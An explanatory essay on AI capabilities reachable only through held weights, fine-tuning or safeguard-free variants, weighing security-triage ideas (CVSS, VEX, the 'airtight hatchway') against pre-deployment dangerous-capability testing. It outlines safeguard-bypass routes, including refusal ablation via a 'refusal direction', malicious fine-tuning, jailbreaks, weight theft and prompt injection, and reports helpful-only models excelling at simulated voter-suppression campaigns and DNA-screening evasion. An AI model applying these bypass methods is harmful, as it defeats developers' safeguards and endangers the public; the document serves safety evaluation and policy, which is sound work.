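# AI capabilities reachable only through weights, fine-tuning or safeguard-free variants, and the deployment risk they carry

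## Ways to reach a model's behaviour

Companies that build large AI models limit what their products will do for the public. Each product runs on a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Someone who holds the weights, trains them further, or runs a version without the product's limits can get behaviour from the model that a customer typing prompts may not. People disagree about how much this behaviour should count when a developer judges whether a model is safe to deploy. Software security teams triage reported flaws by whether and how urgently they need fixing, and usually discount those no attacker can reach. Many evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities deliberately test for behaviour that no ordinary user can reach. Others count only marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already pose.

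Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 as a closed-weight model, which means people cannot download its weights and can use it only through the developer's service. Before release, Anthropic placed the model in a simulated set of social media platforms that imposed account bans and rate limits. It gave the model tools for opening accounts, posting and tracking metrics, and told it to run a campaign of several weeks to depress turnout for a candidate. The version trained for release refused. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that a "helpful-only" version, with reduced training against harmful requests, scored a median of 29.5 out of 32 over eight attempts at the hardest setting. This version scored 28.5 in a second scenario, about inflaming divisions between demographic groups.

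Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive against its threshold for harmful manipulation. The scores are near the maximum the simulation can measure, and Claude played the targets, so nobody knows whether the campaign would sway real voters. Even if it would, the public product would still refuse a customer who asked for the same thing, so whether that product is dangerous would depend on what produces the refusal and who can get round it.

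### Weights, training and safeguards

A language model is in practice a large file of numbers. Running it means using those numbers to do arithmetic on text, which anyone with a copy of the file and enough hardware can do without the developer's involvement. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new data. This changes the numbers, often only slightly, and so changes the model's behaviour.

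Refusals come from training too. The AI developer Magic says in its policy, reproduced in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), that "we will train our models to robustly refuse requests for aid in causing harm". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) compares refusal training with a newer method that rewards a model for giving whatever help stays within safety limits, such as cautions or safer alternatives. Both methods build caution into the model's weights. In controlled experiments, the newer method made answers safer on dual-use prompts (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and about as safe on plainly malicious ones.

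A helpful-only model is a variant trained to comply, without the training that makes a model refuse. The term is slightly imprecise. Anthropic describes its own variant in one place as having no safeguards and in another as having reduced harmlessness training, so it may still refuse some requests.

Classifiers are separate programs that read a model's input or output and can block an exchange or redirect it. When a classifier on Claude Fable 5, an earlier public model, detected a cybersecurity request, an older model called Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Fable 5 therefore performed much like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks, although the model without safeguards was far better than Opus 4.8 at developing exploits. Such switching can mislead outside evaluators. In one coding test that nominally measured Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received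 a valid response.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four kinds. A developer can keep dangerous knowledge out of the model (by filtering the training data or training the model to unlearn it), train the model to refuse, control it with filters and monitors, or restrict who may use it. A copy of the weights keeps the first two safeguards but loses the others, because filters, monitors and access rules exist only where the developer runs the model.

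Even the safeguards that travel with the weights are vulnerable to model tampering, which changes the model's weights or internal activations rather than its inputs. One such technique, refusal ablation, needs no training. The attacker compares the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, takes the difference as a "refusal direction", and edits the weights so that they no longer add anything to the activations along that direction.

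### Six levels of access

Chat users have the least access. They type messages, and every conversation includes the developer's system prompt, a set of standing instructions. Those instructions strongly affect the model's behaviour in some areas. In multi-turn tests about suicide and self-harm, Anthropic's September model responded appropriately 94% of the time (±7 points) on claude.ai and 60% of the time (±14 points) through the programming interface with no system prompt. Similar tests on elections showed no real difference, with figures of 88% and 90%. A chat user who wants what the product withholds has to find a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent.

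The API (programming interface) lets a paying developer write the system prompt or leave it out, attach tools, and send requests by script. It also gives the caller direct control of a long context, the text the model takes in at once. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the limit for Claude Fable 5.2 at one million tokens (fragments of words), which leaves room for many worked examples meant to shift the model's behaviour. The model's trained refusals and its developer's classifiers still apply.

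Some developers also sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, and the developer trains a private copy of the model on them and hosts it. The customer changes the weights without holding them, and the developer can screen both the uploaded data and the altered model's outputs. If the screening fails, customers could use the service for malicious fine-tuning, which aims to remove refusals or to increase harmful ability as far as possible.

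Vetted customers may get a less restricted variant. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is for general use, while Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity for people and organisations that pass a verification programme. In June 2026 Anthropic likewise gave the earlier Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI for its cyber-capable models, and Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic kept the split in its November release. The less restricted variant is still not a helpful-only model. Even with no added production safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of malicious requests in a coding-agent test of 61 prompts, each run ten times.

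Some staff at the company developing a model can query helpful-only versions, unfinished snapshots from training, and models with the classifiers switched off. Outside evaluators sometimes get part of this access for a test.

The last way is to have full possession of the weights. The holder can run the model unmonitored for as long as the hardware lasts, fine-tune it on any data, or edit its internals. The developer cannot withdraw the copy.

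In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose terms for the access that outside evaluators get. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on custom data and a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word. White-box access adds the activations and the gradients (the signals that steer training), and lets the evaluator define what fine-tuning optimises for.

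Charnock and colleagues' scheme classifies access by how deeply someone can inspect or change the model, not by how many safeguards remain. Querying a helpful-only model counts as black-box access because the evaluator only types prompts and reads outputs, yet almost no customer can do it. Fine-tuning on custom data counts as grey-box access, but an ordinary customer can buy a screened form of it. They give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure service. The six levels are therefore not strictly ordered, since a fine-tuning customer has deeper access than a vetted customer in one respect but may face more safeguards.

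| Level of access | Closed-weight model: who normally holds it | Open-weight model: who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | Anyone with an account | Anyone |
| API with own system prompt and long context | Any paying developer | Anyone, through a hosting company or on their own hardware |
| Fine-tuning service | Customers, for those models on which the developer sells it | Anyone with suitable hardware; no service needed |
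| Less restricted variant | Organisations and individuals that pass vetting | Anyone who strips the safeguards, or finds a copy that someone else has stripped |
| Internal staff access | Some employees; outside evaluators in part and for a time | Employees, before release and for unreleased versions |
| Full weights | A limited group inside the company, and anyone who steals a copy | Anyone |

In the left-hand column, most steps downward cross a security boundary, a line that one party must not cross without authorisation. In the right-hand column, almost all of these boundaries merge into one. "Anyone" does need some equipment, but the toolkit that Dombrowski and colleagues built can fine-tune or ablate models of up to roughly 300 billion parameters (individual weights) on a single server with eight high-end graphics processors.

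### Capability, behaviour and reach

Whether Mythos 5.1 is dangerous depends on three things that people often confuse. Capability is what the model can do without restrictions. Behaviour is what it does as deployed, with its safeguards on. Reach is which behaviours a particular person can trigger with the access they have.

A model's behaviour is a poor guide to its capability. Anthropic ran the influence-campaign test on four helpful-only models, and their median scores in the turnout scenario ranged from 18.5 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 29.5 for Mythos 5.1. The trained versions all refused, so someone who tested only the released products could not have told the strongest from the weakest. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that helpful-only Opus 5, which scored 23.5 in the same scenario, was well below what an autonomous operation would need. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports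 that in an earlier round, Anthropic's latest models at the time refused nearly every task with safeguards in place. Without safeguards, two models completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic thought they would still need substantial human direction.

Evaluators have to draw out a model's capabilities through prompting, tools or fine-tuning, because they cannot read them off the weights. This is called elicitation, and a weak attempt gives a low score even if the model could do better. A measured capability is therefore closer to a lower bound than an upper bound, though a score in a simulation may still overstate what would happen outside it.

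Dombrowski and colleagues combine capability and behaviour in one measure, a model's effective dangerous capability, which they define as its capacity to give accurate, actionable answers to harmful requests. They estimate it by multiplying how often the model complies with harmful open-ended questions by how often it answers correctly on a multiple-choice test of related but mostly benign knowledge. For example, a hypothetical model that gets 70% of the knowledge questions right and complies with 5% of harmful requests scores 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 95%, the score rises to 0.665, although the model has learned nothing. They call the difference, 0.63, the safety gap.

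Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stand-in. A better test would pair realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, but they knew of no such test and thought that publishing one could be a security risk. Picking the right answer from four options requires much less ability than talking someone through a laboratory procedure. The score also doesn't account for how widely available the stripped model is, since it would be the same whether the model was kept on one company's servers or released for public download.

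Developers already make decisions that involve capability, behaviour and reach together. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. The companies were worried about capability and responded by changing behaviour, but whether that response is enough depends on reach.

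### An illustrative formula

A simple sum shows how the pieces combine. It is an illustration, not a method that any developer is known to use. For each route $i$ to the dangerous behaviour, let $a_i$ be the chance that someone with harmful intent gains that access within a year, $f_i$ the chance that the remaining safeguards then fail, and $h_i$ the harm that follows if they do. The expected harm is

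$$R = \sum_i a_i \times f_i \times h_i$$

This example uses invented numbers to compare two routes into a closed-weight model. Somebody with bad intentions certainly has a chat account, so $a = 1$. The safeguards fail to stop that person with probability 0.02, and the resulting harm is 20 units. The harm is limited because jailbroken help is unreliable and the developer may notice and close the account. The chat route therefore contributes 1 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.4.

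Theft of the weights is much less likely, say $a = 0.002$, or once in five hundred years. But a thief can remove nearly every safeguard, so $f = 0.95$, and can then work unwatched and fine-tune the model for the purpose, so we can put the harm at 1,000 units. On these numbers, the expected harm is 1.9 units, almost five times that of a route that is open every day.

That result depends heavily on the harm figures. If a success did equal damage by either route, chat would contribute about ten times as much risk as theft (0.02 against 0.0019), so theft contributes more only if each success is more than about ten times as harmful. Raising the failure rate of the chat safeguards from 0.02 to 0.2 would also make chat the larger contributor, at 4.0. If the developer instead published the same weights, $a$ for the weights route would rise to 1 and its contribution would increase five-hundredfold,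 to 950, before any allowance for what attackers could already get elsewhere.

Adding the terms can also count the same harm twice, because the routes are not independent. An attacker who fails with one will try another, and a single jailbreak may work at several levels. Using the sum also means assuming that the attacker is the one with access. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf, such as an email, and turns the model against that user. The attacker needs no account with the developer, only a way to get the text in front of the model.

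## The view that only hazards within an attacker's reach count

Security engineers argued about privileged access long before language models existed. People regularly report software flaws that only someone with special rights could exploit, and the software's maker has to decide whether to fix them. Raymond Chen, who has worked on Windows for more than thirty years, answers such reports on his Microsoft blog and thinks many of them describe no flaw at all.

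### The airtight hatchway

In *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (July 2026), Chen discusses a report that an attacker could bypass Windows security policies by changing certain entries in the registry, the system's database of settings. He agrees that this is true, but explains that only an administrator can change those entries, which exist so that administrators can set the policies. Chen compares the report to calling a door lock insecure because the door opens from the inside.

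He answered a more stubborn finder in *Reporting on what you could do once you get to the other side*. The finder had noticed that a program would load a malicious library file placed in a protected Windows directory. Writing to that directory takes administrator rights, so the attacker would gain no new privileges. The finder objected that administrator rights are trivial to get and that nearly all malware gets them early on. Chen replied that this makes no difference, because an administrator can already do anything the malicious file could do and can switch off any defence the program might add.

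This reply holds even if $a$ (the chance that an attacker gains the access) is 1 in the formula above. The reported flaw would still add nothing, because the attacker could do the same harm without it. This is the no-gain argument. People often confuse it with the barrier argument, that few attackers will ever get the access a flaw requires. If that is true, $a$ is small, but a small chance of a very large harm may still matter.

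### Scoring a flaw

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10, treats the two arguments differently. FIRST, the non-profit that owns the system, defines three values for a metric called "privileges required". "None" means that the attacker needs no prior access, "low" means that they need the rights of an ordinary user, and "high" means that they need significant control over the vulnerable component, such as an administrator has.

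Under version 3.1, when a flaw affects only resources under the same security authority, the base score is the sum of two parts, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place:

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times [1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)]$$

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times AV \times AC \times PR \times UI$$

$C$, $I$ and $A$ are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other letters stand for the attack vector (where the attacker can launch the attack from), attack complexity, privileges required and user interaction.

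An attacker can exploit some flaws over the internet, at will and without help from any user, and cause a total loss on all three impact measures. Each total loss has a weight of 0.56, so the impact of such a flaw is 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³), or 5.87. If the attack needs no privileges, $PR$ is 0.85 and exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85, or 3.89. The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, a "critical" score. If the same attack needs administrator rights, $PR$ falls to 0.27 and exploitability to 1.23. The sum is then 7.11, which rounds up to 7.2.

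Applying the barrier argument therefore lowers this flaw's score by 2.6 points, which still leaves it rated "high". Only the no-gain argument can reduce a score to zero. FIRST tells scorers to count only the access, privileges or other negative outcome that results from the attack. An administrator who ends up as an administrator has gained nothing, so $C$, $I$ and $A$ are all zero, and the formula then gives a score of zero, as it would for Chen's registry report, however easy the attack is.

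The weights reflect expert judgment rather than measured frequencies, so 0.27 against 0.85 does not mean that an attack is a third as likely. FIRST's working group assigned severities to real flaws and adjusted the formula until it roughly reproduced them. NIST (2022), the US standards institute, notes that no ground truth was available and that the equations rest on expert opinion. Experts also disagree about individual barriers. For one flaw listed in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for GitLab Inc.* (2020), GitLab, the vendor, rated the privileges required as "none", while NIST rated them as "high" because it judged that the attack needed administrator-level access.

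### Code that never runs

Most software includes libraries written by other people, and a scanner that recognises a library flags every known flaw in it. Reachability analysis checks whether the product ever runs the flawed code and, if so, whether an attacker can influence what goes into it. For example, the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, did not affect applications that used OpenSSL only to generate random numbers, because they never called the flawed function.

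A supplier can publish such a finding in a Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) document, a machine-readable statement that marks a particular product as affected, not affected, fixed or under investigation for a known flaw. *Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2022), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, lists five reasons for marking a product "not affected".

| Reason | When it applies | Example |
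|---|---|---|
| Component not present | The product does not include the flawed component | A product with no Java code cannot have the Log4j flaw |
| Vulnerable code not present | The component is there, but without the flawed code | The compiler removed the function |
| Vulnerable code not in execute path | The product never runs the flawed code | OpenSSL used only for random numbers |
| Vulnerable code cannot be controlled by adversary | An attacker would have to exploit at least one other flaw first | The vulnerable network ports are off, and the user has no access to turn them on |
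| Inline mitigations already exist | Built-in protection, which neither attacker nor user can disable, completely blocks known attacks | The port is on, but a firewall inside the device blocks access to it |

Documentation for DevGuard, a security tool, advises analysts to work down this list in order, because the earlier reasons are stronger claims and easier to verify. DefectDojo, a triage tool, classifies both unreachable code and code the adversary cannot control as false positives. NTIA, another US agency, says in a summary of VEX that a "not affected" status means the flaw needs no remediation. CISA is a little more careful and describes the statuses as help for customers' decisions, not as final. CISA has since moved the document to its archive of possibly outdated material, though DevGuard and DefectDojo both build on its five reasons.

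### How AI companies sort reports

Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems depends largely on what an attacker can do to somebody else. A prompt injection is "critical" if it lets the attacker steal another user's data, or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim clicking anything, and "important" if the victim has to click. Microsoft doesn't assign severity ratings to harmful content. It decides only whether a report about content is in scope, and it looks mainly at finished services rather than experimental or internal-only systems. A finding about a helpful-only variant on a company's own servers would probably be out of scope.

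In an article on jailbreaks, Microsoft argues that a jailbreak's severity should depend entirely on its consequences. It treats harmful content shown to a single user as an isolated incident with limited harm. That is easier to accept for instructions for a petrol bomb, the article's own example, than for instructions for making a pathogen.

Google similarly excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session from its rewards for AI bugs in October 2023. A year later, its *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave three reasons. Jailbreaks typically affect only the user's own session, which makes their impact hard to assess. Duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify, and Google pays only the first person to report a bug. A model may also have infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be infeasible. Google added that jailbreaks do real harm and that it would fund some research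 on them through grants. Ionut Arghire of *SecurityWeek* reports that Google's newer AI reward programme still excludes them.

Only one of those three reasons concerns who gets hurt. The other two concern running a bounty programme, and would apply equally to a jailbreak that helped someone kill thousands of people. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which needs a fix, from an "abuse risk", which often comes with a useful feature and calls for protections against exploitation at scale. A language model's knowledge of biology fits the second description fairly well.

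OpenAI and Anthropic have dealt with the problem through separate programmes. In March 2026 OpenAI opened a public bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers third-party prompt injections that hijack a victim's agent (a model that acts on the user's behalf with tools), provided the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks are out of scope there too, but OpenAI runs private campaigns for certain kinds of harm. One of them, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the model to answer five biosafety questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. In July OpenAI made this a continuing private programme, added GPT-5.6 and raised the reward to $50,000.

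Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of harmful questions. Anthropic gives accepted participants a set of harmful biological questions to try and free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers. Conventional flaws such as privilege escalation go through a different channel.

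All these jailbreak bounties pay people for getting past a product's safeguards through its inputs. None of the published scopes clearly covers the discovery that a model becomes dangerous once its holder has altered the weights. Google comes closest, since its 2023 rules cover attackers who tamper with training data, but only where the model's output then changes a victim's account or data. Both Microsoft and Google do cover extraction of the weights. Microsoft rates it as critical for highly confidential weights and low for public ones, and Google accepts reports of attacks that extract the exact weights of a confidential model. Chen would presumably approve of these extraction rules, because they place the flaw in whatever gave the attacker access.

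However, a bounty scope determines which outside reports a company will pay for, but the company's view of risk is broader. Anthropic pays outsiders for jailbreaks of its deployed safeguards and also tests helpful-only models itself, as in the influence-campaign test.

### Filing a finding about altered weights

Suppose that staff at an AI company fine-tune a closed-weight model and find that it now gives detailed help with a pathogen, which no prompt had made it do before. The company sells no fine-tuning for this model, so nobody outside it could do the same without first stealing the weights. A security engineer would file the finding as unreachable because it matches CISA's fourth reason, that an attacker would need to exploit at least one other flaw first.

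The other VEX reasons fit less well. "Component not present" would apply only if the model lacked the dangerous knowledge altogether. To use "not in execute path", the company would need something like a trace of the program. An analyst can follow a program's calls from function to function, but no one can list all the prompts that might bring out a given behaviour in a model. The company could therefore say only that the prompts people tried did not work, which is a weaker claim than the one a software supplier makes about OpenSSL.

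A model's refusals and classifiers also do not meet CISA's standard for an inline mitigation, which must completely prevent exploitation by known attack vectors, because jailbreaks are a known attack vector. Microsoft advises its customers to assume that any generative model could be susceptible to jailbreaks, and OpenAI's offer of $50,000 for one suggests that it has not ruled them out. The case for "not affected" therefore depends almost entirely on the security protecting the weights.

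The no-gain argument therefore has little force here. Simon Farnsworth, a reader commenting on an earlier hatchway post by Chen, described the pattern these bogus reports share. An attacker who already has permission to do something modifies a component to do the same thing, then reports a flaw in the component. The administrator in Chen's examples fits this pattern exactly, but a thief with a model's weights does not, because having the weights doesn't mean knowing how to make a pathogen. If the altered model teaches the thief how, the thief has gained something, and the people at risk have no connection to the computer system.

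The barrier argument remains, and in CVSS a barrier lowers the score without reducing it to zero. Scoring the finding literally would still give zero, but for a reason unrelated to who can reach the behaviour. The impact metrics cover the confidentiality, integrity and availability of computer systems, and instructions for making a pathogen need not damage any of them.

### What the approach gets right

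Giving less weight to hazards outside an attacker's reach is still useful, because a company that treated every theoretical weakness as urgent would have less time for the flaws that attackers are using. Reports about administrators disabling security features are so common that Chen wrote about them twice, having forgotten the first post. A reader of the July post added that Microsoft has to spend the same effort on triage whoever sends the report. Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year it offered rewards for them, and about one in six led a product team to change something.

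An AI developer faces a similar choice when it divides its safety staff's time between making closed weights resist fine-tuning and fixing a jailbreak that works today for anyone with an account. If nobody outside the company can alter the weights, fixing the jailbreak should usually come first.

Triage by reach also filters out findings that are true of nearly everything. In his 2024 post in the hatchway series, Chen discussed a report that an attacker could take over a program by overwriting a function pointer, a stored address that tells the program which code to run. The demonstration first gave the attacker full control of the program's memory. Chen pointed out that an attacker with that much control could use any component that has function pointers, and he asked whether the finder considered all function pointers vulnerabilities. A report that fine-tuning removed a model's refusals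 has much the same weakness. Dombrowski and colleagues' toolkit makes removing refusals routine for open-weight models, so the result reveals little about a particular model unless it also shows what that model can do once it complies.

The discipline is also useful because anyone who reports a hazard has to name an attacker, the attacker's initial access and what the attacker gains. Warnings about dangerous AI capabilities often leave out at least one of these.

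The drawbacks of this approach are harder to judge, because CISA, FIRST and Chen explain how to discount a flaw but don't measure how often attackers later exploited flaws that had been dismissed as unreachable.

### Objections from inside the security field

CISA acknowledges that attackers combine flaws in the document that sets out the five reasons, but it puts chained attacks involving future or unknown risks out of scope. The fourth reason, by definition, holds only until the attacker finds one more flaw. Anthropic makes some allowance for combined flaws in its security bounty by letting researchers include several vulnerabilities in one report when they need to in order to show the impact.

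The finder in the function-pointer case made this objection to Chen, explaining that full control of memory was only a stand-in for some other flaw that would let an attacker write to any address. Chen answered that this other flaw would be the real vulnerability, and that an attacker who had it would not need the component in the report. His answer is convincing for Windows, where what the system contains hardly matters once an attacker controls everything. With a model, the contents matter a great deal, because stolen weights are much worse if they can teach someone to make a pathogen.

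One of Chen's readers mocked the finder who thought administrator rights were trivial, comparing the report to a complaint that a bank leaves its money lying around inside the vault. A bank knows how much money it holds and builds its vault to suit, but an AI company that has never tested its model with the safeguards off doesn't know how well it needs to protect the weights. A security engineer can accept this without giving up much, because the test result would help the company decide how much to spend on guarding the weights and wouldn't have to be treated as a flaw in the model.

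Boundaries also move. In its guidance on the VEX reasons, DevGuard warns that if someone later removes a mitigation, the justification "silently becomes false". CVSS can represent such a change by letting an organisation override the published value for privileges required if its own set-up requires fewer. This would raise the score of the flaw computed above from 7.2 back to 9.8. For a model, the boundary moves when the developer starts selling fine-tuning, publishes the weights or has them stolen.

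The usual reply is to repeat the triage whenever something changes. This works for most software because the supplier can still issue a patch, and it would work for a fine-tuning service because the developer can withdraw it. It fails once the weights are public because no one can recall the copies. The developer therefore has to find out what altered weights can do before releasing them, and a theft would come without notice.

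Defence in depth, which means adding protective layers behind the first, seems to count against the hatchway argument more directly. If engineers protect the inside of the room, they can't believe that everything inside is irrelevant. A reader asked Chen whether Microsoft had ever patched a flaw on the far side of the hatchway as defence in depth. Chen didn't name one, but replied that Windows has many secondary defences, including one that makes memory locations hard to predict and another that checks where a program is about to jump. He added that engineers still fix the underlying vulnerability if it is valid. The finder in the function-pointer case had quietly switched off the jump check to make his demonstration work.

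Chen distinguishes general layers, which make many attacks harder, from separate repairs for every flaw an intruder might use. Developers can build general layers for models too. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one, since the protection remains in a stolen copy. But the same material may be useful to legitimate biologists, and a model's refusals don't show whether the filtering worked.

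## The view that models must be tested with safeguards removed

A model may refuse to explain how to make a pathogen whether or not it knows how. Many people who evaluate dangerous capabilities therefore remove the refusals before testing. They want to find out what the model can do before they ask who could get it to do so.

### Why evaluators look behind the refusal

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) lists the ways an attacker might get past a closed-weight model's safeguards after release. Jailbreaks have continued to work as defences have improved. Customers can use a fine-tuning service to undo refusals, and researchers have repeatedly got harmful training data past the developers' moderation. Outsiders or staff may steal the weights. Nobody can try every future jailbreak in advance, so a test of the finished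 product gives only a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do with it.

Google tested only the safeguarded version of Gemini 1.5 for dangerous capabilities, and noted that it refused more often than earlier models. But when Bowen and colleagues were writing, Google's cloud service let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 with no restrictions on the data, so they could easily have trained the model to stop refusing.

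Someone who prioritizes flaws by reach would say that Google should have fixed the fine-tuning service. Evaluators can agree and still want to test the model without refusals, because Google would need to know what it could do in that state to judge how urgent the fix was. Bowen and colleagues think such tests are worth running even if attackers are extremely unlikely to get around the safeguards, because the company has to prepare for the worst case.

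Some people have access to models without safeguards from the start. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes the risks of models that companies develop and use internally. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, gives the example of helpful-only image models, which can produce extremely photorealistic pictures of any scene. If the public knows that such models exist, people can distrust suspicious pictures, but if not, a malicious user may fool them. METR concludes that companies should focus more on earlier testing and better forecasting instead of adding more tests just before release.

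### From a helpful-only model to a decision

The first step is to make the variant, which can take more than saving an early copy of the model. Developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so a version without refusals may never have existed. In that case, as Bowen and colleagues explain, someone has to train one for the tests. This variant should do at least as well as the finished model on uncontroversial tasks, or the developer will be measuring a weaker model.

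For Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several training snapshots and a helpful-only version. It reported the highest score on each test as an estimate of the model's maximum capability. This keeps one variant's weakness at a task from lowering the estimate, although the best of several noisy scores tends to be slightly too high.

The next step is to compare the scores with a threshold. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain known weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons.

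Opus 5 scored 0.802 and 0.872 on two long virology tasks, where Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.59, while experts averaged 0.221. In another test, it had to provide DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus without alerting the companies that synthesise DNA. It succeeded against at least one screening method for seven of ten pathogens, but would have had to do so for all ten to reach even Anthropic's lower level of concern.

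There is no formula for deciding from these scores whether a model passes CB-1. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about this, and it treats Opus 5 as having passed because the model is broadly more capable than earlier ones that it already treated that way.

The CB-2 decision depended even more on judgment. Opus 5 roughly matched the earlier Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and both models beat three-quarters of the human participants on one task, predicting and designing RNA sequences. Anthropic also gave each model 24 hours and a $10,000 budget to design 30 proteins that would bind to one target but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. In one run, an early snapshot of Opus 5 stopped trying to distinguish the targets and delivered 17 unranked designs. In another, it delivered none and produced no output for the last eight hours. Anthropic cited these results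 among its reasons for concluding that Opus 5 was the weaker model and did not cross CB-2. Three runs are not many for a judgment about new biological weapons, but they revealed a weakness that the shorter tests had missed.

The last step is to choose protections. Because Anthropic treats Opus 5 as a CB-1 model, it uses real-time classifiers, controls who can be exempted from them, runs a bug bounty, gathers threat intelligence and prepares rapid responses to jailbreaks. It also has security controls to prevent theft of the weights. The test of the helpful-only model thus informs both the safeguards on the public product and the security of its weights. Anthropic thinks the remaining catastrophic risk is low but not negligible.

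Anthropic also used the helpful-only Opus 5 for the influence-campaign test. In the scenario about inflaming social divisions, it scored 26.0 out of 32, compared with 23.5 for Mythos 5.

### Allowing for refusals in the tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In biology, a model has "High" capability if it can meaningfully help novices create known threats that could cause such harm. It has "Critical" capability if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

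OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, for the High level, the company tested the model with its trained refusals and counted every refusal as a correct answer. For the Critical level, it also tested a helpful-only version.

The adjustment for refusals can decide the result. Suppose a test has $n$ questions, of which the model answers $c$ correctly and refuses $r$. Its score can then be

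$$\text{raw} = \frac{c}{n} \qquad \text{adjusted} = \frac{c+r}{n} \qquad \text{answered only} = \frac{c}{n-r}$$

One of OpenAI's tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed at each stage of making a biological weapon. Astra's raw score was 63.33%, or 38 questions. Counting refusals and evasive answers as correct raised the score to 90%, or 54 questions, so there must have been 16 such answers. OpenAI's threshold was the experts' consensus score of 80%, so Astra passed only on the adjusted score.

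SecureBio, a non-profit that tested Astra for OpenAI, excludes refused questions from the score on some of its own tests. Here that method would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. It works if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, but those may well have been more specialised. The adjusted score is an upper bound, and it makes a model look more capable whenever its developer trains it to refuse more. OpenAI attributes the large jumps in some of Astra's scores mostly to its safety training. Testing a helpful-only model would have measured performance on the refused questions directly, without the need for an adjustment.

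Astra was above the threshold on two of the other three High tests and below it on the third, with or without the adjustment. OpenAI treats Astra as having High capability.

In the Critical tests, models had to predict the results of unpublished experiments. Astra scored 0.528 on a test about the shells of viruses used in gene therapy, below the 0.600 threshold. OpenAI gives both variants' scores for three new tests.

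| What the model had to predict | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations change the function of a human protein | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| How a virus that infects bacteria will evolve (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The helpful-only version was slightly better on two tests and slightly worse on the other, and far from any threshold. Astra apparently lacked the ability to do better on these tasks, which refusals would have hidden if OpenAI had tested only the trained model on plainly harmful requests. The thresholds are tentative. OpenAI says they were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

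SecureBio also tested more than one variant of Astra, using a version with trained refusals but no production classifiers for its knowledge tests and a helpful-only version for some longer tasks. When asked to reproduce biological AI models from published papers, helpful-only Astra reached 83% of the published performance and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 69%. On a test of evading DNA screening, helpful-only Astra scored 0.728 and helpful-only Sol scored 0.726. One of Astra's answers was the first SecureBio had seen get full marks on both criteria, though expert reviewers were unsure whether it would work in practice.

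The cyber results led OpenAI to tighten its security before it released the model. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI strengthened the protection and encryption of the weights, isolated test environments more strictly, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new standards. By the time it released the model on 3 September, it had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold.

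### What a test without safeguards shows about the public product

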